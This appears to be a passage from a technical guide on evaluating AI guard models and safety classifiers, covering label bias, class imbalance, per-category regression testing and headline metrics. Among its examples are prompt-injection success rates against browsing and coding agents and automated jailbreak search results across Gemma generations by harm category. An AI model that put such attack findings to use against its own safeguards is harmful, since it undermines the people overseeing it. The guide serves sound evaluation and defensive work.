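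Newer models still show the bias, though not always in the same form. In *BiasICL* (2025), models that read medical images gave a diagnosis more often as its share of the examples in the prompt rose, and the relationship was nearly linear.

In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether steps in a chain of reasoning were correct. On one task, Qwen3.5-27B was given 689 examples, 77% of them labelled "correct". It then accepted 350 of 358 correct steps but rejected only 42 of 104 incorrect ones, for a total accuracy of 84.8% and a balanced accuracy of 69.1%. A separate prediction model given the same examples rejected 93 of the 104, so the examples contained enough information to catch many more of the incorrect steps. But Mo and colleagues didn't try a balanced set of examples, so the skew may not be the only reason Qwen3.5-27B missed them.

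Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) test this more directly in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. They had a Llama 3.1 8B judge grade the same 200 answers to questions about videos, changing only the four examples in its prompt between runs. Human annotators accepted 113 of the answers (56.5%). The last column is calculated from the error counts.

| Examples in the prompt | Judge accepts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Agreement with humans |
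|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (set A) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (set B) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |

With mostly "accept" examples, the judge rejected only 21 of the 87 answers that humans rejected. But its overall agreement with humans was between the levels it reached with the two balanced sets, so total accuracy wouldn't have revealed the bias. Mostly "reject" examples didn't have the opposite effect, perhaps because the judge already leaned towards accepting. The results were similar on a second dataset. However, only one set of examples had the "accept" skew, and it also contained a different mix of question types.

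A model can favor one label even when the examples in its prompt are balanced. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on balanced test sets. With the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and four or more examples in any order, Qwen3.5-9B answered "safe" at most 3% of the time. With the labels "clean" and "toxic" and eight examples, it answered "clean" 46% of the time. In about three quarters of the cases where a model gave nearly every input the same label, it had already leaned toward that label before seeing any examples. The choice of label words can therefore cause a bias that looks like the effect of skewed examples.

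Together, these studies are good evidence that the bias persists in recent open models. They don't cover the leading commercial models of late 2026, so anyone who uses one of those as a judge should test it for this bias.

### Choosing candidates on a skewed development set

A developer can also introduce the bias after training, when choosing between prompts, thresholds or checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) on a development set. Suppose versions 1 and 2 are checkpoints from the same training run, and the development set has the same class mix as the running example. A developer who chooses by total accuracy will pick version 2, even though version 1 has the higher macro average. If the developer makes dozens of choices this way, each will tend to favour the benign class.

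The dominant class can also be a harmful one. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a Polish safety classifier with five categories and tested it on a benchmark in which 97% of the items involve crime. Labelling every item as crime only would give a micro F1 of 0.910. When they chose thresholds on this benchmark, the classifier flagged crime in every safe text, because the benchmark contained almost no safe text and low thresholds therefore caused few false positives there. Refitting the thresholds on data with enough safe text fixed this, but the classifier then missed more of the adversarial prompts.

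### Telling a label preference from memorised items

A model can also score well because it has memorised test items. Górski and colleagues found that 899 of the 900 items in one public benchmark were in their training data, so they excluded the benchmark. New test items help to distinguish memorisation from a preference for the common label, which needs different remedies.

| Problem | New items, same mix | New items, more from the rare class |
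|---|---|---|
| Preference for the common label | Rare-class recall and total accuracy stay about the same | Recall stays about the same, total accuracy falls |
| Memorised items | Rare-class recall falls, total accuracy may fall only a little | Recall falls, total accuracy falls further |

The gap between training data and held-out data should be calculated for each class. In the Tennessee study, a model that trained on the whole random sample had a fatal-crash F1 of 98.5% on those same crashes, compared with 17.4% on unseen crashes in the other experiment. A model that simply preferred "no apparent injury" would have missed fatal crashes in its training data too, so memorisation is the better explanation. Accuracy fell by only nine points, from 90.5% to 81.4%. (The two figures come from separate training runs, so the gap is approximate.)

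A quick way to check whether a model favors one label is to compare how often it gives each label with how often that label is correct. In the reasoning task above, Qwen3.5-27B labeled 412 of the 462 steps (89%) "correct" when 77% were correct. But matching frequencies don't show that the answers are right. With example set A, the video judge accepted almost the same share of answers as humans did and still got 82 of 200 wrong.

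A model is responding partly to the labels if the share of items it flags changes a lot when "safe" and "unsafe" become "clean" and "toxic", or when (A) and (B) change places as in Hu's Safety-Flag tests. Zhao and colleagues replaced the item with "N/A", which should make both labels equally likely, but after one positive and one negative example, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

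A language model used as a classifier sometimes refuses to answer or gives an answer the scoring software can't read. Dropping these items is safe only if they are spread evenly over the classes, and they often aren't. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful text without the hate, and the texts they refused were generally more toxic than average. Classification is a different task, but a guard or judge model could refuse for similar reasons.

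Missing answers can also be concentrated in a single category. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort German survey responses into 22 categories. Almost all of the model's missing answers were in the category "no reason", where it failed to classify more than 60% of the responses. The researchers kept these responses in the data because dropping them would have inflated F1 for that category.

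Suppose a model gives no usable answer for 40 harmful and 10 benign prompts out of the 2,000 in the running example. It flags 140 of the remaining 160 harmful prompts and 18 of the remaining 1,790 benign ones.

| Treatment of the 50 unusable answers | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 87.5% | 1.0% |
| Counted as "not flagged" | 70% | 1.0% |
| Counted as "flagged" | 90% | 1.6% |
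| Counted as wrong | 70% | 1.6% |

When a product's guard gives no usable answer, the result counts as a flag if the product blocks the prompt and as no flag if it lets the prompt through. For a benchmark, counting unusable answers as wrong is the safest default, as long as the report also gives their number in each category. These rules apply to the classifier's own output. When evaluators grade a model's answers to users, a refusal is a valid answer for the judge to assess.

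Scoring software sometimes rejects valid answers. Guo and Yuan found that some models split "toxic" into two tokens, so software that read only the first token treated correct answers as invalid. Sometimes unusable answers are too few to matter. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* dropped 56 of 42,000 pairs because the judge gave no clear label. Counting all 56 as harmful would have raised the harmful share only from 3.66% to 3.79%.

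### Remedies and their costs

**Class weights** multiply the loss on each rare-class example by a factor w. For a model that fits its training data perfectly, this also multiplies the odds it gives to harm:

Model's odds of harm = w × true odds of harm

With w = 9, a prompt with a 10% chance of being harmful gets a score of 50%. Flagging at 50% is then the same as training without weights and flagging at 1 / (1 + w), the cost-based threshold from the section on thresholds. Both raise the same number of false alarms. The weighted scores are no longer true probabilities, but dividing their odds by w recovers them.

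Real models don't fit perfectly, so weights can also help them learn what rare items look like. In *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026), removing the weights from classifiers of polarising text lowered macro F1 from 0.80 to 0.72, as the models defaulted to predicting the majority class. The benefit may not carry over to new data. In the Polish classifier, weights raised macro F1 on data like the training set but lowered it on the outside benchmark. Developers who fine-tune a proprietary model often can't set weights, as *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) points out, and have to change the training data instead.

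**Focal loss** reduces the weight of easy examples. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with p = 90% keeps 1% of its loss, while one with p = 10% keeps 81%. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) notes that gains from weighting and focal loss on the rarest classes are often modest and depend heavily on the settings.

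**Resampling** changes the mix of the training data and distorts the scores in the same way as weights. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* compared six approaches, including oversampling that raised the harmful share from 3.6% to 20%. After this oversampling, a score of 50% would correspond to a true probability of about 13%. On the validation data, oversampling worked best for two of the five classifiers, weighted loss for one and focal loss for another, while the fifth did best with no remedy.

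*DT-Guard* (2026) discarded items instead, cutting about 1.12 million samples to 812,000 to reach a mix of 55% safe, 39% unsafe and 6% borderline. In *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025), oversampling, which duplicates rare items, generally made small models worse, and one fell from 63.2% accuracy to 0.7% on a health-prediction task. *HealthSLM-Bench* also grouped the training items by label, so that each batch contained only one label, which may have contributed.

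Generating new examples avoids duplicates, but it is hardest for some of the most serious harms. When Górski and colleagues tried to generate self-harm prompts, a content filter blocked all but 14 of 200 requests. They used templates instead, which produce less varied text.

*TWGuard* compared a guard trained on naturally skewed data, 7% of it unsafe, with one trained on balanced data. Balancing raised recall from 94.0% to 96.2% and the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%. On the 665 test prompts, the balanced guard caught three more unsafe prompts and raised four more false alarms, too few to say which guard is better. The balanced training set was also only a seventh the size of the skewed one.

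**Adjusting the threshold** leaves the model unchanged, so it is the easiest remedy to try. In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) tested it on 45 classification tasks with conventional machine-learning models. Choosing the threshold on validation data raised F1 by 0.059 on average. For the three model types that accept class weights, the average gain was 0.067 from adjusting the threshold alone and 0.055 from combining it with weights. The gain was largest with 15 to 40 common items per rare one. It was smaller beyond 100 to 1, probably because the validation data then contained too few rare items to choose a threshold reliably. Thirty of the tasks used artificial data and none used language models, so the exact figures may not apply to guard models.

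**Few-shot prompts** need balanced examples, and their results need to be averaged over several sets of examples. In the video study, changing a single example moved the judge's acceptance rate by up to 18 points. If a model still gives nearly everything the same label, calibration can correct its scores by subtracting an estimate of the bias. Guo and Yuan tested two such estimates in 45 of these cases. Using a neutral input such as "N/A" restored balance in 16 cases, while using the average score of the test batch restored it in all 45. But their test sets were half positive. In traffic where harm is rare, the average score is close to that of a typical benign message, so subtracting it could lead a guard to flag about half of all benign messages.

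Choosing models or prompts by macro score keeps the largest class from dominating the choice, but it gives small categories a lot of influence. In the Polish benchmark, the vulgar-language category has four positive items in the test data and a fifth of the weight in macro F1. A developer who compares dozens of checkpoints by this score may pick one that did well on those four items by chance.

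## Comparing two versions category by category

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built". A model can score better on the whole set and still have a regression, a fall in performance from one version to the next, in some of its categories. To find regressions before a release, a developer can take these steps:

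1. Decide how large a loss is acceptable in each category.
2. Run both versions on the same items, with the same settings, system prompt and judge.
3. In each category, count the items that only the old version got right ("lost") and those that only the new version got right ("gained").
4. Test whether chance could explain the difference, and calculate how large the true loss might be.
5. Compare that with the limit from step 1, and read the lost items.

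A developer has to set the limit before seeing the results, because afterward it can usually find a reason to accept them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises a related problem with Anthropic's biological-risk tests of its November 2026 models. The scores rose, but Anthropic judged that the models had not reached its next risk threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision.

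Scores from two separate publications can't replace step 2. The summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card reported a harmless-response rate of 97.84%. After updates to the test, Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 listed Mythos Preview at 95.86% and Mythos 5 at 97.09%. Mythos 5 therefore looks 0.75 points worse than Mythos Preview when compared with the older figure, but 1.23 points better when both scores come from the June card.

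### McNemar's exact test

Here are the items gained and lost when version 2 of the guard model replaces version 1 in the running example.

| Category | Prompts | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,800 | 8 | 80 | +4 points | Below 0.0001 |
| Fraud | 120 | 8 | 14 | +5 points | 0.29 |
| Self-harm | 60 | 20 | 2 | −30 points | 0.0001 |
| Weapons | 20 | 7 | 1 | −30 points | 0.07 |
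| Total | 2,000 | 43 | 97 | +2.7 points | Below 0.0001 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which uses only the prompts that one version got right and the other got wrong. Prompts that both got right, or both got wrong, are no evidence that either version is better. If the versions were equally good at a category, each of the prompts used would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split between gains and losses at least as uneven as the one observed.

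For self-harm, 22 prompts changed and two of them were gains. There are 2²² = 4,194,304 equally likely sequences of 22 tosses. One has no gains, 22 have one gain and 231 have two:

p = 2 × (1 + 22 + 231) / 4,194,304 = 0.00012

The factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. For weapons, eight prompts changed and one was a gain:

p = 2 × (1 + 8) / 256 = 0.07

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. Accuracy fell by 30 points on both self-harm and weapons, but only the self-harm drop is significant, with p well below 0.05. The rise in total accuracy is also highly significant, so a developer who tested only the total would have strong evidence that version 2 is better and no sign of the self-harm problem.

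Using the same prompts for both versions makes the test more sensitive. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different prompts, gives a p-value of 0.11 for weapons.

McNemar's test still assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 60 self-harm prompts were 20 requests in three wordings each, the 22 changes might come from as few as eight requests, and the p-value would be far too small. The developer should then average the results for each request and use a paired permutation test, which also works when each version answers the same prompt several times. The test randomly swaps the two versions' results within each request, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed difference. With a single yes-or-no result per request, the permutation test is the same as McNemar's exact test.

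Prompt injection attacks on Mythos 5 in coding tasks succeeded at least once in 8 of 40 scenarios without extra safeguards and in 11 of 40 with them. Anthropic tested this unexpected difference in the June card with a paired permutation test. The p-value was about 0.45, so there is little reason to think the safeguards did harm. McNemar's test gives the same value if five scenarios got worse with the safeguards and two got better.

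Comparing two runs of version 1 is also useful. Many language models give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so some prompts will count as lost even if the model hasn't changed. If version 1 loses five self-harm prompts on its second run, about five of version 2's 20 losses in that category may also be noise, and the developer shouldn't look for a cause for every loss.

### A loss that is not significant

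A report on version 2 could truthfully state that it found no statistically significant regression on weapons, but the best estimate of the change is still a loss of 30 points. Many readers would wrongly take the statement to mean that there was no regression. If we take as given that results changed on eight of the 20 prompts, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 40 points to a gain of two, so nearly all of it is losses.

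With only 20 prompts, the test had little chance of finding a significant difference. If version 2 had lost five weapons prompts and gained none, a fall of 25 points, the p-value would have been 2/32 = 0.06. At least six losses are needed for a p-value below 0.05, so a fall of less than 30 points in this category cannot be significant.

A test on 20 prompts often misses larger drops in accuracy too. Suppose version 2 would lose 35% of all weapons prompts and gain 5%, the same rates as on these 20. The test would then find a significant regression only about 45% of the time. With 60 prompts, that rises to more than 90%.

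The developer in this example should read the seven lost prompts, which takes a few minutes, and write more prompts. If the seven have something in common, such as slang that version 1 handled correctly, that is better evidence of a real regression than a drop in the p-value from 0.07 to 0.04 would be.

### Making the new version prove itself

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed and rejects it only if there is enough evidence. This favours the new version, most strongly in the smallest categories. A developer could avoid finding regressions by testing on very few prompts.

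A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an established one. The developer fixes a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and the new version passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than that. For a category with n prompts:

Change = (gained − lost) / n

Standard error = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n

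Lower limit = change − 1.645 × standard error

The version passes if the lower limit is above minus the margin. The factor 1.645 gives 95% confidence in one direction, since the developer is only worried about losses. With a margin of five points, the results are:

| Category | Change | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | +4 points | +3 points | Pass |
| Fraud | +5 points | −1 point | Pass |
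| Self-harm | −30 points | −41 points | Fail |
| Weapons | −30 points | −50 points | Fail |

(The formula is unreliable for only 20 prompts, but no reasonable method would put the limit for weapons anywhere near −5.)

The fraud category shows how the two tests differ. The gain there wasn't significant, so the developer can't claim that version 2 is better in that category, but can claim that it is no more than five points worse.

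No version could pass on weapons with this test set. Even if version 2 had given exactly the same answers as version 1 on all 20 prompts, the true share of lost prompts could be as high as 14%, by the calculation for zero failures in the section on small categories. Getting below 5% takes 59 prompts without a single loss. In practice some answers will change in both directions, and the number of prompts needed depends on how many. For a new version that is really as good as the old one to have an 80% chance of passing:

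n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of answers that change / margin²

| Share of answers that change | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 248 |
| 20% | 124 | 495 |

Choosing the margin requires a judgment about harm that can't be derived from statistics. With a margin of zero, a new version exactly as good as the old one would pass only about 5% of the time. A ten-point margin for self-harm prompts would mean accepting that the guard might miss another one in ten of them.

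Small losses can also add up over several releases. With enough prompts, five releases in a row may each lose four points on self-harm and still pass a test that allows a five-point loss from the previous release, leaving the guard 20 points worse. Also comparing each release with a fixed older version would catch this.

The main objection to non-inferiority tests is that they block good releases when data are scarce. Version 2 raises 72 fewer false alarms than version 1, and a developer may not want to give up that improvement because the test set has too few weapons prompts. But an inconclusive result is still a valid one, and a developer who releases the model anyway can report it. Dropping the small category from the test would be the worst response, because it makes the rule easy to pass without making users safer.

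### Testing many categories at once

If a developer tests 20 categories at the 0.05 level and nothing has changed in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The chance is lower with small categories, where McNemar's exact test gives a significant result less than 5% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests.

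With four categories, the cutoff is 0.0125. The self-harm result, at 0.00012, would be significant even after correcting for 400 categories. But the correction makes changes in smaller categories much harder to detect. The chance of detecting the 30-point fall on weapons drops from about 45% to about 21%. With 20 categories, version 2 would have to lose ten of the 20 weapons prompts and gain none for the result to be significant. A developer testing 16 policy areas in seven languages would run 112 tests, and would need 13 losses with no gains.

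Holm's method and the Benjamini-Hochberg method are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k for k tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same protection against false findings as Bonferroni and always finds at least as many differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is designed only to keep the expected share of findings that are false below 5%, so it can find more. Neither would change the conclusion about the weapons category in the running example.

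All of these corrections reduce false reports of regressions, but they also cause some real regressions to be missed. Before a release, missing a real regression is usually worse, because it reaches users, while investigating a false one only takes an afternoon. It makes more sense to investigate every category with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 or a large fall, and then retest those categories on new prompts. The category with the largest fall out of 20 has probably had some bad luck as well, so its first result will tend to exaggerate the loss. Correction is more useful for a published claim that a competitor's model has got worse in some category.

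Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If a new version has to pass in every category, testing more categories makes it harder for a good version to pass. A version that is as good as the old one in all 16 categories, with an independent 80% chance of passing each test, has a 3% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance of passing all 16 to 80% would take about 2.4 times as many prompts per category. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because testing more categories doesn't make it easier for a bad version to pass.

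### Self-harm in Anthropic's June 2026 card

The June card's headline figure for harmful requests is the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The card also reports results for particular areas. The figures below are for the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
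|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, single requests | 95.86% (± 0.24) | 97.46% (± 0.13) | 97.09% (± 0.20) |
| Self-harm, single requests | 99.60% (± 0.26) | 99.21% (± 0.23) | 99.67% (± 0.22) |
| Self-harm, whole conversations | 70% (± 13) | 61% (± 10) | 54% (± 14) |
| Child safety, whole conversations | 85% (± 5) | 89% (± 3) | 89% (± 5) |

Between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the overall rate rose by 1.23 points while the score for conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by 16. This resembles the running example but has a different cause. The overall rate covers only single requests, so it would not have reflected the fall even if self-harm had been weighted more heavily. On single requests about self-harm, Mythos 5 did slightly better than either earlier model. Checking whether a total hides a regression therefore requires knowing which tests it includes as well as how it weights them.

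If the ± figures are 95% margins and we treat the two results as independent, the 16-point fall has a margin of about 19 points, so chance alone could explain it. The margins imply only about 50 conversations per Mythos model, so the fall amounts to about eight more failures for Mythos 5. A paired test might still find the fall significant. McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if the two models' results differed on no more than 12 of the 50 conversations.

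Anthropic still calls the fall a regression, which seems right because its policy experts also read the conversations. They found that Mythos 5 suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm more often, advice that is clinically contested, and was more likely than Mythos Preview to introduce a diagnosis the user had not mentioned. Its responses to hopelessness had improved, but overall they judged it slightly weaker than both earlier models in this area. For child safety, the conversation score rose by four points, which is within the margin of error according to the card. When safety results are uncertain, it is sensible to accept a regression more readily than an improvement.

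The system prompt made a larger difference than the change of model. Fable 5, which shares its core model with Mythos 5, scored 58% on these conversations without a system prompt and 96% with the claude.ai prompt, which Anthropic had revised to address the problems its experts found. Companies that build their own products on the model don't get that prompt automatically, so the 58% score may be more relevant to them.

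Comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 is harder because the card averages Opus 4.8's results with and without extended reasoning but reports Mythos 5's only with it. Mythos 5's overall rate is 0.37 points lower, which is more than the combined margin of 0.24 points, but some of that gap could come from the difference in settings.

Anthropic also warns against comparing the conversation scores across categories, because each category has its own grading rubric and some rubrics are harder than others. Mythos 5's 89% on child safety and 54% on self-harm don't show that it handles self-harm worse. Two versions can be compared within a category if they were graded with the same rubric. The differences between rubrics also make it hard to justify one margin for every category, since a five-point loss under a strict rubric may be less serious than the same loss under a lenient one. A macro average would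 combine scores that aren't comparable.

The same card reports a clearer regression on prompt injection. In tests of the models controlling a web browser without safeguards, attacks succeeded at least once in 19 of 129 scenarios for Mythos Preview and in 71 of 129 for Mythos 5. These totals are enough to test the change, even without results for each scenario. The evidence for a regression is weakest if none of the 19 are among the 71. Mythos 5 would then have lost 71 scenarios and gained 19, and McNemar's p-value would still be below 0.0001. In the coding tests, the count rose from 0 of 40 to 8 of 40. Because Mythos Preview had no failures there, the split must be eight losses and no gains, which gives a p-value of 0.008.

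Yet the card describes the Mythos models as Anthropic's most resilient to date against prompt injection. That is true on an outside benchmark that gave attackers 100 attempts, where their success rate fell from 6.1% for Mythos Preview to 4.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was investigating the coding regression. It also developed updated browser safeguards that cut successful attacks on Mythos 5 to zero in the same 129 scenarios.

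### Later cards, and OpenAI's result on hate

Anthropic's later summaries compare each model mainly with recent ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 and did about as well in conversation tests, with some differences. This comparison doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 recovered the loss on self-harm between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so small losses could add up unnoticed over several versions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's conversation results were in line with those of Opus 4.8, but its answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. Answers can change in important ways without changing the score, which is another reason to read them.

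OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on disallowed requests that combine text and images. OpenAI writes that Astra generally improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Reporting the regression is better than omitting it, but this description could fit a fall of half a percentage point on 2,000 requests or a fall of 25 points on 20, and only the first would be reassuring. Readers need the number of requests, how many only Astra handled correctly, how many only Sol did, and a confidence interval for the change.

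OpenAI describes Astra as "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol on its other tests of harmful requests. "On par" is a claim of non-inferiority, so it should come with a margin. If it only means that no difference was statistically significant, a model could meet that standard simply because the tests had few items. OpenAI also cautions that the scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. Using later versions is reasonable for someone deciding whether to upgrade today, but it makes slow drift over several releases harder to see.

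### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compares four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Mitra used an automated method to search for prompts that would get harmful answers from each model in seven categories of harm. An attack counted as successful if a judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the response as both harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the search three times per model, each with a different random seed, and averaged the results.

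| Attack success rate | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Harassment | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

The overall rate rose by 14.7 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Nearly all of this rise came from cybercrime and misinformation, while smaller changes in other categories roughly cancelled out. Gemma 4 has the lowest overall rate of the four, but more than half of the misinformation attacks still succeeded. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4, the overall rate fell by almost seven points while the misinformation rate tripled.

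The category figures are very uncertain. The three searches on Gemma 2 gave success rates of 11%, 81% and 50% for cybercrime, and the standard deviation for misinformation on Gemma 4 is 31 points. The judge's verdicts are also uncertain. Mitra rechecked 46 "harmful" verdicts with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which agreed with 34 of them, but with only six of nine on misinformation.

Three searches per model are also too few for any difference to be significant. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. Even if every result for one model is higher than every result for the other, two of those 20 divisions are that extreme, so p can't be lower than 0.10. The first version of the paper reported p-values of about 0.03, which Mitra has since withdrawn, attributing them to a software error. That version also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack,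 which gave rates two to three times as high. Four searches per model could bring p down to 0.03, but a difference would need six to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all seven categories.

A simpler part of the study supports a stronger conclusion about Gemma 3. Mitra gave each model the same 400 harmful requests without any search, and 5.2% succeeded against Gemma 2 and 11.3% against Gemma 3, or about 21 and 45 requests. Even if the two models failed on entirely different requests, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.005. Gemma 3 is therefore probably worse than Gemma 2 on these requests, provided that the requests are reasonably independent and the judge makes similar errors on both models.

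However, when the items are attacks, testing both versions on the same ones can greatly underestimate how often the newer version can fail. Prompts that the search had found against Gemma 3 succeeded against Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, but a new search against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time. For attacks, a fair comparison runs a new search against each version with the same budget and repeats it often enough to treat each search as one result.

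## Choosing a headline number and writing the report

Comparing the two versions category by category produces a table of results, but most readers will remember only one number from it. The developer's choice of headline number can change which version looks better.

### Seven ways to combine four categories

The table shows seven ways to combine the four category accuracies from the running example. The severity weights are listed in the order benign, fraud, self-harm, weapons.

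| Headline number | Version 1 | Version 2 | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled total | 93.4% | 96.1% | Every prompt matters equally, so large categories matter most |
| Severity weights of 1, 2, 3 and 3 per prompt | 91.6% | 92.1% | A self-harm or weapons prompt matters three times as much as a benign one |
| Severity weights of 1, 3, 6 and 6 per prompt | 89.8% | 87.7% | A self-harm or weapons prompt matters six times as much as a benign one |
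| Equal-weight mean | 81.3% | 68.5% | Every category matters equally, whatever its size |
| Geometric mean | 80.8% | 64.1% | Halving the accuracy is equally bad in any category |
| Harmonic mean | 80.3% | 59.8% | A point matters far more in a category that is already weak |
| Worst category | 70% | 40% | Only the weakest category matters |

The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. The harmonic mean is four divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both equal the plain mean when all the scores are the same. When the scores differ, both are lower than the plain mean, and the harmonic mean is the lowest of the three. With version 2's scores, one more point on weapons raises the harmonic mean about six times as much as one more point on benign prompts.

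Each of these numbers depends on assumptions. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that a score combining missed harms and needless refusals always assumes how bad each kind of error is and what share of items is unsafe. It therefore reports results separately for each type of test and treats any combined score as a new use of the benchmark that needs its own justification.

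The equal-weight mean gives harmful prompts three times the weight of benign ones, because three of the four categories are harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 75%, more than version 2. Averaging the three harmful categories first, and then averaging the result with benign accuracy, avoids this. Version 1 then scores 85.8%, version 2 scores 78.7%, and the guard that flags everything scores 50%.

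No mean can guarantee good performance in a particular category. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, whatever the weights, one system can have a higher weighted arithmetic mean than another while being worse on the dimension that matters most. The same can happen with geometric and harmonic means. Suppose one guard gets 100% in three categories and 40% on self-harm, while another gets 70% in all four. The first guard's arithmetic mean is 85%, its geometric mean 79.5% and its harmonic mean 72.7%. The second guard's is 70% on all three, so it ranks lower despite being better on self-harm. The paper concludes that a composite score may be used to rank systems that already meet the minimum requirements, but not to decide whether they meet them.

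Reporting the worst category's accuracy protects against this, but that number is very sensitive to chance. Suppose a guard's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten categories, and each category has 20 prompts. There is about a 60% chance that at least one category scores 65% or lower. Adding more small categories tends to lower the worst score even if the guard stays the same.

### Severity weights

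When most items count as severe, severity weights can change the score much less than their size suggests. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gave weights of 3, 2 and 1 to questions about life safety, compliance and general matters. The weights changed the error rate by about 4%. The 150 questions had a total weight of 386, so at least 86 of them had the top weight, and weighting could not have raised the error rate by more than about 17%.

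In the running example, the severe categories are too small for moderate weights on prompts to change which version scores higher. With a weight of 1 for benign prompts and 2 for fraud prompts, version 2 stays ahead until the weight for self-harm and weapons prompts reaches 3.5. If the developer instead applies weights of 1, 2, 3 and 3 to the category accuracies, version 1 leads by 78.3% to 59.9%. A report that uses severity weights therefore has to include the weights and whether they apply to prompts or to category accuracies.

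The report should also show whether other reasonable weights would change the conclusion. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) combines eight scores for business assistants, using weights meant to reflect an organisation's tolerance for risk. It repeated the comparison with equal weights and with a third set, and the order of the systems on long queries didn't change. The same check on versions 1 and 2 would show that their order changes, which is more useful to know than either weighted score.

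Another option is to let readers set the weight. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines a safety score s with a capability score c, on the view that a more capable model can do more harm:

Score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The reader chooses w on the dashboard. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets 90 if w is 0, 60 if w is 0.5 and 40 if w is 1. The reader can also choose whether each item counts as its average or its lowest score across several test conditions. These options suit a public tool, but a developer could still pick the settings that make its model look best and report that score.

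### A leaderboard that penalises weak areas

HiveTrace's *Methodology* describes a leaderboard for guard models that builds its final score in three steps:

1. The score for a dataset is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content caught and the share of safe content let through.
2. The score for a group of related datasets, such as jailbreak tests, is the harmonic mean of the dataset scores.
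3. The final score is the geometric mean of the group scores.

On the running example's test set, step 1 gives version 1 a score of 86.3% and version 2 a score of 82.0%. The gap is larger than on balanced accuracy (87.0% against 84.5%) because version 2's two rates are further apart. This score improves on both F1 and the equal-weight mean by giving zero to a guard that flags everything.

The harmonic mean penalises weak areas less than HiveTrace suggests when it writes that the weakest dataset "defines the group score". Three datasets at 90% and one at 50% have a harmonic mean of 75%, only five percentage points below their plain mean. The page also says that the geometric mean penalises imbalance more strongly, which is true compared with a plain mean, but the harmonic mean is stricter than both.

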